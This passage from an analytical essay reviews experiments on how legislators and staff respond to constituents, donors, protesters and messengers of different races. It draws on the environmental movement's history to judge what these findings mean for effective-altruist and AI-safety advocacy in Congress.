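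Congressional staff have trouble judging what their constituents want. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, surveyed 101 senior staffers in 2016 and compared their guesses with polling from their districts and states. Ninety-one percent underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Staffers tended to assume that constituents agreed with them. Those who relied more on business and conservative groups for information guessed less accurately, while those whose bosses faced close elections generally guessed no better. A favourable poll is therefore not enough to convince an office that voters support a bill.

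The staffers also imagined receiving letters about a bill. When the letters came from employees of a large local company, 62% thought them very or somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34% when they came from ordinary constituents and 29% when they came from members of a nonprofit citizens' group. Each group had only 17 to 36 staffers, so the last two figures are too close to tell apart, but the higher figure for company employees is less likely to be due to chance. *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, by Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, describes how offices also ask stakeholders for their opinions, which helps groups that an office already knows.

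Money can help a group get meetings with policymakers even when few voters support it. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. The group asked 191 House offices to meet with about a dozen of its local members, all of whom had given to political campaigns. Its emails called these members "local campaign donors" when writing to 64 randomly chosen offices and "local constituents" when writing to the other 127.

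The supposed donors met the member of Congress or the chief of staff in 8 of 64 offices (12.5%), compared with 3 of 127 (2.4%) for the supposed constituents. About half the offices in each group offered a meeting with someone, so mentioning donations mainly got people a more senior listener. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its fivefold size depends on about six extra meetings. Meetings also don't guarantee results, since legislators in the two groups were equally likely to sponsor the bill.

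Donors don't get special treatment everywhere. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, sent requests for public records to local governments in five states and found no evidence that donors did better. Handing over documents asks much less of a town clerk than a half-hour meeting asks of a chief of staff, so this result is compatible with donors getting more meetings. According to *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a study of foreign lobbying, legislators favour people who can offer electoral support or useful information about policy. Technical expertise can therefore get a campaigner a meeting without votes or money, and it made the movement's fellows useful to Senate offices.

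### Does the messenger's race matter?

Wouters and Walgrave also varied the marchers' diversity and found no significant effect. Some politicians saw only Afghan and African asylum-seekers, while others saw white Belgians marching beside them. Effective altruism's situation is almost the reverse, because greater diversity would mean adding Black members to a mostly white group.

Local politicians in Sweden cared much more about protesters' demands than their backgrounds. *Asymmetric Responsiveness* (Leuschner, 2024) described an imaginary school-funding protest to 1,124 of them, varying the protesters' age, sex, neighbourhood and demands. The politicians then said how likely they were to meet the protesters, raise the matter with their party or put it before the local assembly. On the resulting five-point scale, the estimated effect of sharing the protesters' politics was 1.44, compared with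 0.19 for sharing their migration background, which could be chance. The reported p-value implies that the true figure for background is probably between about −0.1 and 0.5, so protesters of similar background may have a moderate advantage, but it would still be much smaller than the effect of politics.

Koetke and colleagues gave their climate scientist a name that suggested she was white (Claire Miller), Black (Shanice Banks) or Latina (Maria Rodriguez). Participants trusted all three about equally and penalised arrogance in each. With roughly 120 participants per name, the study could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a point. The sample was also not very diverse, so the study can't show how Black participants reacted.

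In medicine, a messenger's race has made a large difference to Black listeners. Marcella Alsan and colleagues offered free health checks to Black men in Oakland, California, and randomly assigned about 640 of them to Black or non-Black doctors. After talking with their doctor, men assigned to a Black doctor were about 18 percentage points more likely to agree to tests and vaccinations. The difference did not appear when the men had only seen the doctor's photograph. If AI policy works similarly, sending Black colleagues to hold long conversations with Black legislators or community groups might achieve far more than putting a Black spokesperson on a leaflet.

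Race also affects how legislators treat individuals more than the protest experiments suggest. Leuschner cites David Broockman's finding that Black state legislators were more likely to answer a Black person's email even when the sender lived outside their district and couldn't vote for them. Danish politicians were less responsive to ethnic minorities even when the writer promised a vote. But Broockman's emails asked for personal help, and a legislator may help someone with unemployment benefits while rejecting their views on AI.

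Prejudice can also make diversity a disadvantage. Leuschner describes research in which observers judged protests by ethnic minorities as more violent, whether or not they were. Wouters (2019), in *The Persuasive Power of Protest*, argues instead that diverse participants help win public support because more observers can identify with them. Both findings may be right, since a protest by a single minority isn't diverse in Wouters's sense.

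### The environmental movement

American environmentalists faced much the same accusation a generation before effective altruists did. In March 1990 the SouthWest Organizing Project, a community group in Albuquerque, sent ten leading environmental organisations a letter with more than 100 signatories. The signatories accused the organisations of shutting people of colour out of decisions and of protecting the environment at the expense of working people. They asked the organisations to stop working in communities of colour within 60 days, and not to return until people from those communities made up 35–40% of their staff.

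Environmental organisations changed slowly. In *The State of Diversity in Environmental Organizations* (2014), the sociologist Dorceta Taylor examined 191 nonprofits, 74 government agencies and 28 foundations. People of colour made up no more than 16% of staff or board members in any of the three groups, but over a third of the American population. By the early 2020s, their share at the larger nonprofits was roughly a third, according to Green 2.0, which campaigns for diversity in the field. Nonprofits report to Green 2.0 voluntarily, and its total combines Black staff with other people of colour.

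Being mostly white didn't stop these organisations from winning. In 1990, the year of the letter, Congress greatly strengthened the Clean Air Act with large majorities from both parties. Congress also passed the major environmental laws of the 1970s when the movement's leaders were overwhelmingly white.

Other groups did more to shape policy on environmental justice, which concerns pollution that falls mainly on poor and minority communities. Black residents of Warren County, North Carolina, protested against a toxic landfill in 1982. Five years later, a report from the United Church of Christ showed that race predicted the location of hazardous waste sites better than income did. Hundreds of activists of colour held a summit in Washington in 1991, and in 1994 President Bill Clinton ordered federal agencies to address such harms. Congress put $3 billion into grants for environmental justice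 in 2022, but President Trump revoked Clinton's order in January 2025.

Those activists got results long before the big organisations diversified. The main harm from the big organisations' whiteness may have been that people with different priorities built their own movement, much as researchers on AI's present harms and researchers on its future dangers now mostly work separately. The two environmental movements sometimes clashed. Some environmental-justice groups opposed carbon trading, in which companies buy and sell permits to emit, because a refinery could buy permits and keep polluting the surrounding neighbourhood.

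The climate movement's worst defeat in Congress was over a carbon-trading bill to limit emissions, which the House passed by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009 but Senate leaders abandoned without a vote in July 2010. In *Naming the Problem* (2013), Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, argued that environmental leaders had put their effort into a deal with big companies and Washington insiders. They paid for advertising and cited favourable polls, but had no organised network of ordinary people across the states. Conservative groups and Tea Party activists were making it dangerous for any Republican to cooperate. Skocpol contrasted the environmental leaders' campaign with the one for health reform, which had built such a network and won in March 2010.

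Her account fits the later survey of congressional staff, most of whom didn't realise how many of their constituents wanted limits on carbon dioxide. But health reform differed from the climate bill in other ways too. President Obama had put it first, and Democrats from coal states were less divided over it. Unemployment was close to 10%, which made any bill that might raise energy prices hard to win support for.

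In Skocpol's account, the bill failed because the climate groups' leaders were distant from the public, which is a different problem from being mostly white. A mostly white network of churches and farmers in Ohio and Indiana would have addressed much of her criticism. The Tea Party, which helped defeat the bill, was also mostly white, but its members turned up at legislators' meetings and voted in primaries. More people of colour in senior posts might have warned the climate groups about the objections to carbon trading, but most of the votes the bill lacked were those of Republicans and coal-state Democrats, who had other objections.

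The environmental movement's history can't show how much influence a movement loses because of race alone. Besides being mostly white, the movement was wealthy and university-educated, had offices in Washington and depended on foundations, and any of these could have distanced it from voters. Isolating the effect of race would require comparing organisations that were similar except for the race of their staff.

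### What carries over to effective altruism

The lack of a constituency is probably effective altruism's biggest handicap with legislators. The EA Survey's 715 or so American respondents average fewer than two for each of the 435 House districts. Ten times as many members, evenly spread, would still be about 16 per district, roughly the number CREDO Action offered to bring to a single meeting. Far more Americans worry about AI, but legislators may not notice unless they organise. A technology company with a large office in the district could ask its employees to write, and staffers would probably take their letters as a better sign of local opinion.

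The movement's donors can make up for some of this. The CREDO experiment suggests that donors get meetings with senior people more easily than ordinary constituents do, which may be why the movement gained so much influence in Washington with so few members. But bought meetings can also confirm a legislator's suspicions about the movement's motives.

The humility experiments apply less directly. Their participants read about scientists, whom they probably didn't see as lobbyists, and most of the topics were less alarming than extinction. The experiments are still decent evidence that talking down to people reduces trust, but they are much weaker evidence that it loses votes in Congress, because a legislator might find a campaigner arrogant and still support the bill.

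Wouters and Walgrave's result on unity also gives a reason to doubt that AI-safety campaigners could win goodwill by asking for rules on facial recognition as well. Adding a demand for peace in Syria made the march less persuasive, even though hardly any Belgian politician opposed such a peace. Making two separate requests, each with its own supporters, might avoid the problem.

No published experiment seems to have given people the same warning about AI from messengers of different races. Running one with the public would be fairly cheap. If 50% of listeners accepted the warning from a white campaigner and 55% accepted it from a Black one, researchers would need about 1,600 people per version to detect the difference reliably. To measure it among Black listeners, they would need as many Black participants again. An experiment on Congress would be less precise because there are so few offices.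 If all 435 House offices were split between two versions of a meeting request and about half agreed to meet, researchers could reliably detect only a gap of about 13 percentage points or more.
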